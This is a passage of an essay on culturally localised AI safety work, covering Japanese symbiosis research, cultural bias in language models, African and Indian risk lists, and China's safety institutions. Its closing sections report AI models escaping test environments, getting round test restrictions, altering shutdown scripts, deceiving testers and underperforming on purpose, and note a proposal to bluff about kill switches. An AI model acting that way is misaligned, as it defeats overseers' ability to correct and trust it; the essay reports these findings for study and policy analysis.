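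- Analysis of superintelligence, for example by simulating groups of artificial agents to see what values they develop, or by working out how useful humans would be to a superintelligence.
- Guidance, such as encouraging it to care about all intelligent life. He even considers bluffing about kill switches, though he warns that this could destroy trust.
- Human adaptation, including new forms of government and a purpose in life for people whose work has disappeared.

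This agenda differs greatly from most alignment research, but the difference comes from a forecast. Yamakawa argues that a superintelligence is likely to arrive, that it will try to preserve itself and that control may fail. A Californian who agreed could adopt the same agenda without changing any moral belief. Yamakawa allows that superintelligence may be more than a century away, or that somebody may find a way to control it, so the research is a kind of insurance. Its worth depends on how likely control is to fail and on whether anything people do beforehand could still influence the superintelligence.

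Yamakawa says that the field does not rely on any particular culture, and *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) calls it independent of ideology. He also admits that his ideas will reflect Japanese culture because he is Japanese. In 2025, he and others announced *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. The announcement openly contrasts the "guardrails" and "alignment" of Western discussion with a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. This difference involves values, because the signatories want humans and AIs to protect each other's well-being. By that standard, a system that obeyed people perfectly but suffered would be a failure.

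One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control. A defender replied that the manifesto also implies more spending on control, and that coexistence need not be equal. The objection is fair because the announcement uses the phrase "equal terms", although the statement that supporters sign omits it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) says that people will have to change their values along with the machines, whereas Yamakawa wants to preserve current values as far as survival allows. Two research teams that both spoke of "symbiosis" could therefore be working towards different outcomes.

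### Disagreement within a tradition

All three proposals risk treating one reading of a tradition as the view of a whole people. South African philosophers have argued over this in the case of ubuntu. In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) describe a concerted effort to revive the idea after apartheid. People used the word for an ethical theory, a way of life, a personal ideal and a style of public administration, and the government adopted the slogan *Batho Pele*, "people first". They object that politicians appealed to ubuntu to narrow debate about how to live and that its ideals suited only a pre-modern society, and they conclude that ubuntu has reached its end.

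Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, replied that serious research on ubuntu and its political use were only getting started. Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, stood by the original conclusion, and Adeate (2022), in *The end of ubuntu*, was still examining it. The argument from misuse seems the weaker of the two, since politicians also misuse "freedom" and few people conclude that freedom is worthless. The argument from modern conditions is harder to answer in AI research, because an ethic that works among people who know one another needs a further account of what a company owes to ten million users it will never meet.

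The economist Amartya Sen made a broader version of the objection in his 1997 essay *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Some Asian governments were then claiming that Asian cultures valued order and discipline above liberty. Sen answered that Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's people and that no single set of values separates them from everyone else. He pointed to Confucius, who advised telling a ruler the truth even if it gave offence, and to the Mughal emperor Akbar, who defended religious tolerance while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Asian traditions, like European ones, also include strong defences of authority. Anyone who appeals to "Asian values" has therefore chosen some of them and can reasonably be asked to justify the choice.

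Varshney partly anticipates this objection. He admits that his account of Hinduism could be called idyllic, that critics point to the oppression of Dalits (groups below the traditional caste hierarchy), and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial language to justify hostility to Muslims. He describes his own Hinduism as stuck around 1970, when his parents left India. But his technical scheme does not resolve the problem these admissions raise, because if the most powerful families in a district write its correction, the chatbot will enforce their values on everybody else.

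A more careful approach is to specify whose ethics a study covers. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* (2024) limits "African ethics" to principles that reasonably represent the collectivist outlook of many, though not all, sub-Saharan peoples. A hospital in Accra would still need to ask its own patients what they value.

### How much countries differ inside

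A second objection is that people may disagree with their compatriots almost as much as with foreigners. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country want the chatbot to tell the family about the cancer, and 40 per cent do in another country of equal size. The gap between the countries is 20 points, but two people picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time if they are from the same country and 52 per cent of the time if they are from different ones. Nationality accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in opinion in this example.

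On the same figures, one rule for both countries would suit 50 per cent of people, and a separate rule for each country would suit 60 per cent. Asking each patient could suit everyone. In this case, localisation by country is therefore a small improvement on a single rule and a poor substitute for asking each patient.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?*, a 2016 analysis of 558 earlier studies by Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman, estimated that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. The differences between countries still matter, especially on subjects such as religion and sexuality, where national averages are far apart. A system also cannot ask every user about everything. Whether a chatbot should report a crime to the police affects more people than the user, so a society needs a common rule.

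*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that disagreements between reasonable people should stay visible, and that a model's ability to produce varied answers doesn't guarantee this. For instance, a chatbot could explain that families handle such news differently, then ask the patient what she wants. The argument draws on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and Rawls, so training in Western philosophy can also lead someone to reject a single universal answer.

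### What surveys of models and people found

Researchers have tested whether models favour Western values by giving them the same questionnaires as people. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and respect for authority. They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression, and measured how far each model was from the average position of each of 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

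Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the real average for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, but it did not help for the other 19 to 29 per cent. Because the instruction is based on the national average, it also does nothing for a Ghanaian or Korean who disagrees with the majority.

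Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied individuals instead in PRISM, a dataset released the same year. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and views, and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rate the replies. People raised different subjects and preferred different models, and the ranking of models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. This is direct evidence that the choice of raters affects what a company builds, but weaker evidence about regions, because the samples were representative only for Britain and the United States and the conversations were in English.

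Work from 2025 made the questionnaire results look less reliable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that changing a question's format could alter a model's apparent culture. A model that matched a country on some subjects did not reliably match it on others, and instructions to adopt a country's outlook had erratic effects. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Jonathan Rystrøm, Kirk and Scott Hale compared models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found that better command of a language did not consistently bring a model closer to its speakers' values.

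The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants' preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. The researchers traced part of the problem to the way companies collect ratings, because raters usually compare replies from similar models. If every reply to the cancer question recommended telling the patient alone, a rater who would involve the family could not express that preference, and hiring more raters in Dakar or Delhi would not help. The team therefore deliberately generated varied replies and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. None of these studies tested the models released in 2026, so they cannot show whether the newest models still have the same leanings.

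## Rewriting a research agenda for a region

A research team that knows what local people value still has to decide which risks to study first. Regional researchers seldom start from a blank page. They usually take a list of risks that somebody else drew up and revise it, and the documented cases suggest six steps:

1. Take an existing list of risks.
2. Find out who in the region is exposed to each risk, and through which institutions.
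3. Add harms that the list leaves out.
4. Reorder the list by local importance.
5. Choose measures that would show whether a harm is growing or shrinking.
6. Check the result with the people affected.

This sequence is reconstructed from the work of researchers who wrote an African agenda and an Indian risk list, and from reports by the builders of eight working systems. None of them followed it from start to finish. The African and Indian documents both identify local exposures and add harms, but neither ranks its risks or reports consulting the people affected. The order is not strict, because a team can hardly rank harms before measuring some of them.

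### African evidence under borrowed headings

The African agenda is the white paper by Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners. They kept the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report* and used African cases under each. Under malicious use, they describe activists in Zimbabwe who fear that new facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo will be used for surveillance, and scammers in Ghana who use deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Under malfunction, they include power cuts that could stop a diagnostic tool during use. Systemic risk covers jobs, energy, water and electronic waste. Only 11 African countries have a law or policy on electronic waste.

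Local evidence can change the research question even when the topic stays the same. In a rich country, a researcher studying AI and jobs might ask which workers' tasks a chatbot can do. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to its outsourcing association, and several English-speaking African countries have built development plans on such work. Segun and colleagues worry that automation will let foreign firms move the work back to their own countries, which would eliminate jobs and close off a route to development. A researcher in Nairobi would therefore also need to study the decisions of firms in London or New York.

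Some risks changed meaning in the adaptation. The international report treats loss of control as a malfunction, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control. Segun and colleagues place it under malicious use, together with militarisation, and write mainly about drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. They also put dependence on foreign technology under malicious use, with examples such as Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. A ministry can become dependent on a cloud supplier that means it no harm, so this risk would fit better under the systemic heading.

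The evidence is often thinner than the list suggests. Segun and colleagues say that AI-altered audio and bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, but they cite a BBC article whose headline is about false claims over academic qualifications. For deepfakes in Ethiopia's Tigray war, they cite two articles on hate speech on social media, one of which is about Facebook's algorithms. The attacks on health workers during Congo's Ebola outbreaks, which they date to 2018 and 2020, happened before convincing AI fakes were widely available. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many used AI.

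The case from Ghana's last presidential election is better documented. OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was using them to generate comments on its own social media posts. This shows that someone tried to influence the election, but not that any voter changed their mind. The other risks may be just as real, but a team using the paper to choose a topic would first have to confirm that AI contributed to the harm.

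### Where the 26.8 per cent comes from

The paper reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which 160 researchers gathered data in 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. They looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors. A country counted as active if it had at least one. Eleven of the 41 African countries assessed met that standard, which gives the 26.8 per cent, and only Kenya had all three kinds.

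"State activity" is therefore a generous description, because a country could qualify through a university or charity project even if its government had done nothing. Governments could also qualify by doing little. The Kenyan framework that Segun and colleagues describe is a passage in the country's Digital Masterplan that calls for a future AI strategy. On the other hand, the data cover only November 2021 to November 2023, so they leave out the policy framework that South Africa published for comment in 2024. The index also did not assess 14 of the African Union's 55 member states, so the share for the whole continent could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of those was active, to 45 per cent, if all of them were.

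The index's second edition came out in July 2026, but it doesn't update the figure. It covers 135 countries and groups its findings under five dimensions, including "Trust and Safety" (African Wireless Communications, 2026). TechCabal reports that countries in the Global South have increased the number of responsible AI topics in their national frameworks by 83 per cent since the first edition, compared with 35 per cent in developed economies, though most of the frameworks are not binding. In Africa, 79.5 per cent of the index's governance indicators are not covered by any legal framework, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). African governments have probably done more than the old figure suggests, though much of it consists of non-binding frameworks.

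### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues end with five proposals:

- a policy approach based on human rights, which puts the people most vulnerable to harm from AI first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI, from school lessons to free online courses
- an early-warning system for AI-generated fakes and mass manipulation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

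Segun had presented a slightly different list at a webinar in June 2025. According to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account from the University of Cape Town, that list didn't include a forum, and its fifth item was enforcement, "not just legislation". The forum follows a request in the African Union's own AI strategy, so governments may find it easier to accept. But Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and say enforcing such laws remains a problem. A forum could write model rules and bargain with foreign suppliers on behalf of 55 states, but it couldn't make a national regulator act on a complaint.

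At the webinar, Segun suggested that AI regulation should build on protections such as privacy and consumer rights. In its account of the event, EthicsLab asks whether protections for workers, energy supplies and the environment are not equally basic in countries where jobs and water are already precarious. Segun and colleagues don't settle this in their published plan. Its education and early-warning proposals both deal largely with false information, but they never compare the harm from false information with the harm from lost jobs or scarce water. Another speaker, Jantina de Vries, warned that ethics might lose its critical edge if safety absorbs it, because people may come to see political problems as technical ones.

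### ASTRA, a risk list for India

In *ASTRA* (2026), Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, most of them at Ashoka University near Delhi, worked in the opposite direction, starting with individual cases and then grouping them under headings. Their list covers the AI used in India's "digital public goods", large shared systems like the identity scheme Aadhaar and the payments network UPI.

They first collected research and news reports, and picked out five fields in which AI risks came up often: lending, education, law, agriculture and health care. They listed the cases in each field and agreed, over several rounds, which ones were safety risks. They then grouped those cases by theme and worked out how to record when a risk arises, who is responsible and whether the harm is intentional. Finally, they merged the results into a list of 37 types of risk. This version concentrates on education and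 lending.

A case counts as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably remove it. This includes a loan model trained on skewed data, but not the physical destruction of the equipment it runs on. The test is practical because it shows who can fix the problem, but it excludes many of the failures that Orembo stresses, such as a welfare system without appeals. Aggarwal and colleagues do not apply it consistently. Their list includes power cuts in classrooms, police use of facial recognition on protesters without proper regulation, and the loss of routine IT jobs, none of which a better model would solve.

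The entries on bias show what local knowledge adds:

- **Caste.** Credit models trained on upper-caste, urban borrowers treat those borrowers' financial habits as the normal sign of trustworthiness. Caste also changes what privacy means, because many Indians use initials to hide the caste that a full name would reveal.
- **Religion.** Models trained on names can reproduce past rejections of Muslim applicants, and models that use neighbourhood data can do the same to districts where minorities live.
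- **Language.** Speech software built for Hindi and English misreads the filler sounds that tribal pupils make and switches the language of the lesson.
- **Geography.** A model trained on city salaries sees a farmer's seasonal income as erratic, and some "buy now, pay later" systems mark whole districts of the Northeast as high risk.

These biases can overlap. If a lender rejects a Muslim farmer in Assam, her name, her district and her pattern of income may each have counted against her, and the list doesn't show which mattered. A researcher could find out by submitting applications that differ in only one detail, such as the surname.

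ASTRA also takes a good deal from earlier work. Its wording draws on a survey of AI alignment by Ji and colleagues and on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, which had already sorted 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies by timing, intent and who or what causes them. Several of ASTRA's headings, such as toxicity and hallucination, would be familiar to safety researchers anywhere. The list is therefore less bottom-up than its method suggests, but the overlap makes Indian findings easier to compare with foreign ones.

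Aggarwal and colleagues say they match each type of risk to a concrete event, but several entries read more like scenarios, such as foreign hackers who slowly poison a lender's data, or a credit model that infers from a woman's spending that she is pregnant. They acknowledge that India lacks an adequate record of harm from AI. They have not yet interviewed anyone affected, but they plan workshops, user studies at the village-council level and a WhatsApp channel where people could report incidents by voice note.

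### What each list kept and dropped

| | African agenda | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The headings malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk | Sorting by timing, responsibility and intent; headings such as toxicity and hallucination |
| Changed | Loss of control now sits with militarisation, under malicious use | A safety risk is one that a new version of the AI could remove |
| Added | Separate entries for foreign influence, militarisation, and the safety of women and girls | Caste bias, poor connections and outdated devices, public benefits that fail to reach people |
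| Dropped | Biological and chemical attacks | Superintelligence, runaway optimisation, economy-wide job losses, most digital colonialism |

Aggarwal and colleagues dropped both superintelligence and digital colonialism because, they say, India's present public systems have not yet produced such harms. This disappoints people on both sides of the argument about the prevailing framing. By the same reasoning, they should also have dropped their entry on a model that explains how to make harmful biological compounds, since that entry describes no actual event. Segun and colleagues don't explain why they have no entry on biological attacks, although they discuss Ebola as an example of what false information can do. Nothing about the two regions obviously explains why this risk is on the Indian list but not the African one, since an engineered epidemic would be at least as dangerous in Kinshasa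 as in Delhi. A team should write down its reason for each deletion and check that the reason is about the region.

### What eight working systems required

A list of risks protects people only when someone uses it to build or change a system. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how this work happens in eight free, non-profit services in farming, health, education and law. Together, the services operated in India, Bangladesh, Colombia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ghana and supported 18 languages. In June and July 2025, they interviewed ten AI developers and seven experts in the relevant fields for 60 to 90 minutes each. They found six factors that shaped every system.

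| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Language | For farmers in Ethiopia, most models handle Amharic to some extent but not Oromo |
| Institution | Indian teachers would not use AI lesson plans that did not follow the official format |
| Safety | Doctors check each answer from a chatbot for cataract patients before it goes out |
| Task | A reading test has to record children's mistakes, which ordinary speech software corrects |
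| End-user demography | A service for mothers uses text messages, so that women without smartphones can use it |
| Domain | A veterinary chatbot gave advice about goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil words are similar |

They mainly conclude that human resources mattered more than technical expertise alone. The reading test needed about 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers helped to label them. In every state that adopts the lesson-planning tool, teachers need to review about 4,800 plans, roughly 800 for each of six grades, and repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. One developer estimated that collecting and preparing data takes about 80 per cent of the effort in adapting a model.

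The people also have to be available when they are needed. The cataract chatbot worked well because the doctors were already answering patients on WhatsApp. A similar chatbot for community health workers forwarded difficult questions to local experts, who were busy and often replied too late. Some health workers sent the patient away without guidance.

Dennison and colleagues did not compare well-staffed projects with technically stronger ones, so their finding about people is a judgement from interviews, not a measured effect. They spoke to builders and experts rather than patients or farmers, and seven of the eight services operate in India. Two of the researchers had helped develop three of the services, though neither took part in the interviews.

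The teams dealt with accuracy and obviously dangerous answers, but biases of culture, caste and identity "received no attention" because time and resources were short. This bears directly on ASTRA, because Aggarwal and colleagues put caste bias first on their list and these teams were building systems in the same country. Changing research priorities therefore achieves little unless somebody also pays for staff to work on the new ones.

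The same study has a good example of a local measure. FarmerChat, an advice service for farmers, tests speech software with a score that penalises mistakes in farming terms, which make up about a fifth of what its users say. Ordinary error rates count every word equally, but one misheard word can make the whole answer useless, as when a farmer asks about *masoor* (red lentils) and gets advice on mushrooms. General tests can also hide differences within a language. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect.

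### From a risk entry to a study: election deepfakes

Both regional lists include AI fakes in elections. A generic version of this entry might read "somebody uses AI-generated content to manipulate public opinion". Nobody can test that, because it leaves out whose opinion is manipulated, through what medium and with what effect.

The Indian and African entries lead to different studies. Aggarwal and colleagues mention political parties that create digital avatars of dead leaders. If a party openly publishes the avatar, software that detects fakes is of little use, and the question to study is whether voters believe the dead leader would have endorsed today's candidate. Segun and colleagues are more concerned with anonymous fakes that spread in languages few people monitor. They propose software to flag inflammatory stories and fake images or video before they spread widely.

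Suppose a team in Kenya wants to test such a system at the general election due in August 2027. Since the evidence from 2022 is weak, the team would first collect misleading recordings from a local by-election and count how many involve AI. If most are genuine clips with misleading captions, deepfakes should move down the list. If AI fakes are common, the team might ask whether a warning system can get a correction to listeners before most of them have heard a fake recording of a candidate in Kikuyu or Luo.

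The team could collect data by recording local-language radio and asking volunteers to forward suspicious clips from their WhatsApp groups. It would also need some clips whose origin is certain, so it could pay actors to record speeches and clone their voices with their consent. Native speakers would label all the clips.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure when fakes are rare. Suppose the system checks 100,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and it catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine clips. It would be about 98 per cent accurate, but only 95 of its 2,093 alarms would be correct. Checking all the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 350 hours, and staff time was the scarcest resource in the projects that Dennison and colleagues studied. More useful measures would be the share of fakes that the team corrects within six hours, counted separately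 for each language, and the number of genuine recordings that the team wrongly calls fake.

The people affected could still show that these are the wrong measures. Segun and colleagues note that abusers target women in politics and journalism with fabricated content during elections. A woman running for office might point out that a sexual deepfake humiliates her even when everybody knows it is fake, so a quick correction does little for her. For that harm, the team would need to measure how fast platforms remove the clip and whether women withdraw from public life.

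The team would also have to decide who receives the alerts. EthicsLab asks how anyone can build detection systems without reinforcing surveillance. Segun and colleagues propose a system that would monitor social media, messages and radio and warn the authorities as well as journalists and communities, although they write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. A Kenyan team could send its alerts only to journalists and election observers, and delete the names of the people who forwarded the clips.

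## What happens when laws and safety institutes are copied or reshaped

A Kenyan team that detects a cloned voice before an election can publish a correction, but it can't order a platform to take the recording down. That requires a law or a public body, and governments often model these on foreign examples. Since the Bletchley summit, several have set up counterparts to the British AI safety institute, and Brazil's Senate has passed an AI bill that resembles the European Union's AI Act. A government can copy an institution's name and structure without doing the work that made it useful, or do that work under a different name and structure.

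After a safety institute obtains a model, tests it and reports the results, somebody still has to act on them by delaying a release, refusing to buy the system or demanding a repair. The original institutes are weak at this last stage. As Orembo points out, their access to models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them, and the British institute can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. Since the original institutes mainly test and advise, it would be unfair to expect more of their copies.

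### Three accounts of borrowing

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya asked why Southeast Asian governments accepted some foreign ideas and rejected others. He compared two that reached ASEAN, the region's association of states, in the 1990s. One was cooperative security, the idea that rivals should reduce threats by talking regularly instead of forming alliances against each other. ASEAN took it up and helped found a regional security forum in 1994, but replaced the more formal European procedures with its own habits of consensus and informal talks. The other idea would have let members involve themselves in one another's internal affairs. Thailand's foreign minister promoted a mild version in 1998, but most other governments rejected it because it conflicted with their rule of non-interference.

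Acharya calls the successful adaptation of an outside norm "norm localisation". Respected local people take up the norm, remove what clashes with existing beliefs and attach the rest to something their own institutions already value. This is most likely to work when the norm strengthens those institutions instead of replacing them. The account explains why governments accept an idea, but not whether the idea then achieves anything. Critics have long complained, for example, that the many discussions in ASEAN's forum settle little.

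In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard used data on 49 countries to study how well borrowed law works. They measured the effectiveness of each country's legal institutions, which they call legality, by combining ratings of its courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the state would seize property or go back on contracts. Legality was higher where a country had developed its own law, had adapted foreign law, or had a population already familiar with the law it received. It was lower where a country had received foreign law without adapting it or having a population familiar with it, and this mattered more than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Lower legality went with lower income.

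Berkowitz and colleagues explain this "transplant effect" by demand. They argue that people use and improve a law they understand and need, while judges and lawyers struggle with one that doesn't fit local problems. The evidence concerns whole legal systems, many imposed by colonial powers, so it may not apply to a small institute that a government chooses to set up. Judging which countries were "receptive" also takes some interpretation. Still, the evidence suggests that a government should worry more about how to adapt a foreign model than about which one to choose.

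Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, describe a third pattern, isomorphic mimicry. They compare it to harmless snakes that predators leave alone because they have the colours of venomous ones. A ministry can adopt the laws and organisation charts of a successful ministry, and donors and foreign governments reward it for looking right. In Uganda, one of their examples, anti-corruption laws received nearly full marks in an international assessment, although practice lagged far behind. Mimicry can do harm as well as waste money, because a body that looks complete removes the pressure to build one that works. Andrews and colleagues would judge an organisation by whether it solves a problem.

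One institution can fit all three accounts. Its promoters may have skilfully localised an idea for a government that had little use for the work behind it, and foreign recognition may then sustain the institution. A body can look unlike the British institute without being a failed copy. Evidence of whether anyone treats a model differently after it fails a test is more useful for judging the body than its resemblance to the British one.

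### How China got its association

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language press reports and party documents.

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021, the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control, but the regulations of the next two years dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive output. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and business figures signed a one-sentence international statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. China also attended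 the Bletchley summit that November, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes.

At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it should cover. Rival groups then seemed to compete to become the national institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. When the international network of institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among its ten initial members. DigiChina thinks this was at least partly because China had no institute. CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

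This closely fits Acharya's account of localisation. The promoters had standing at home and abroad, and included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. They linked a foreign idea to the leadership's existing goals of gaining a place in international rule-making and balancing safety with economic development. The result left out the British institute's central activity, testing companies' models. Singer and colleagues do not show that anyone removed it deliberately, but they note that the arrangement lets China take part in global discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that could slow its developers.

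CnAISDA's structure as a network of eight existing organisations also spared the government from choosing one winner among competing groups. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. The most surprising member, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development among members more concerned with safety.

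CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. The British institute started with £50 million a year and now has over 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own in June 2025. Later that year, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, reported that an official of China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. It still had no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English.

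CnAISDA's English-only website is hard to explain unless its main audience is foreign, as isomorphic mimicry would predict. But representing a country abroad is also part of an institute's work, and China had just missed a meeting because it had no organization to send. In Paris, CnAISDA presented a document that called for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That July in Shanghai, it held well-attended panels with foreign experts on subjects such as technical ways to verify an international agreement. CnAISDA does therefore represent China abroad, but the value of that work depends on what happens after the meetings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that in official talks between the two countries, too, the backing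 of leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and follow through.

### Who tests models in China

Several of CnAISDA's members already tested models before they joined. Singer and colleagues name CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which test for outputs ranging from content that might damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

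In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published a framework for managing frontier risks and applied it to Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that the British institute developed, so a method of testing reached China without the need for a Chinese copy of that institute.

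Private companies have also begun testing models. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 by Fangcun AI, a safety company. The assessment found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun hopes to sell safety products, so it seems to have more reason to exaggerate faults than to hide them.

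In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely resembled those international firms had made at a summit in Seoul. CnAISDA's slightly expanded version of July 2025 put a little more weight on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among its signatories. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but it also calls compliance around the world "patchy".

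The American research firm SemiAnalysis has since examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, as The Indian Express reports in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 models had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

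These figures probably overstate the problem. The count starts in 2021, before most companies anywhere tested for such dangers, and a company that releases a model in many versions may test only one. Companies may also test without publishing the results. The report has no comparable count for American companies, although several publish safety reports for major models. Still, a hospital or foreign regulator that wants to know how a Chinese model behaves will usually find no test results from its developer.

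Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to assess the safety of their services' output, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. It had no comparable requirement for frontier risks. But the state already knew how to set a test and make companies take it, so a shortage of regulatory capacity, which explains many empty institutions elsewhere, is not a good explanation in China.

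### The warnings of September 2026

In late 2025, Chinese officials had less reason to create such a duty. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Less than a year later, the cyberspace regulator warned about a version of the problem that had already happened.

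Wang Lihong, a senior Chinese official, named five challenges on 1 September 2026. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists them as flaws inherent in the technology, loss of control over models, threats from AI agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". On loss of control, Wang cited frontier models that had escaped from test environments and reached real outside systems. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, then published an essay on six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

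On 14 September 2026, a national standards committee known as TC260 issued the third edition of its AI safety framework under the regulator's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The previous edition had already covered the misuse of open models, and the Carnegie Endowment considered its discussion of jobs a marked advance on the first edition's. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those that arise in its use and those that spread through society. The inherent risks include models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, or deliberately did badly in tests. According to the preface, models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and people should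 watch whether the technology could move beyond human control.

Researchers at the British institute would recognise all of this, but other entries reflect Chinese priorities. TC260 lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, points out that the framework also covers threats to state ideology, and that an appendix makes respect for national sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI. Under another appendix, each AI agent gets an identity and the minimum access it needs, a person approves its riskier actions, and its credentials are cancelled when it is taken out of service.

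A government can fear both a rogue model and an American embargo, so these additions don't prove that the concern about frontier risks is only for show. But the additions could make shared testing harder. Wang also accused some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. The British institute tests Chinese models too, and researchers said in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round the restrictions of one of its test environments. Such findings won't lead to repairs if Chinese officials regard them as propaganda.

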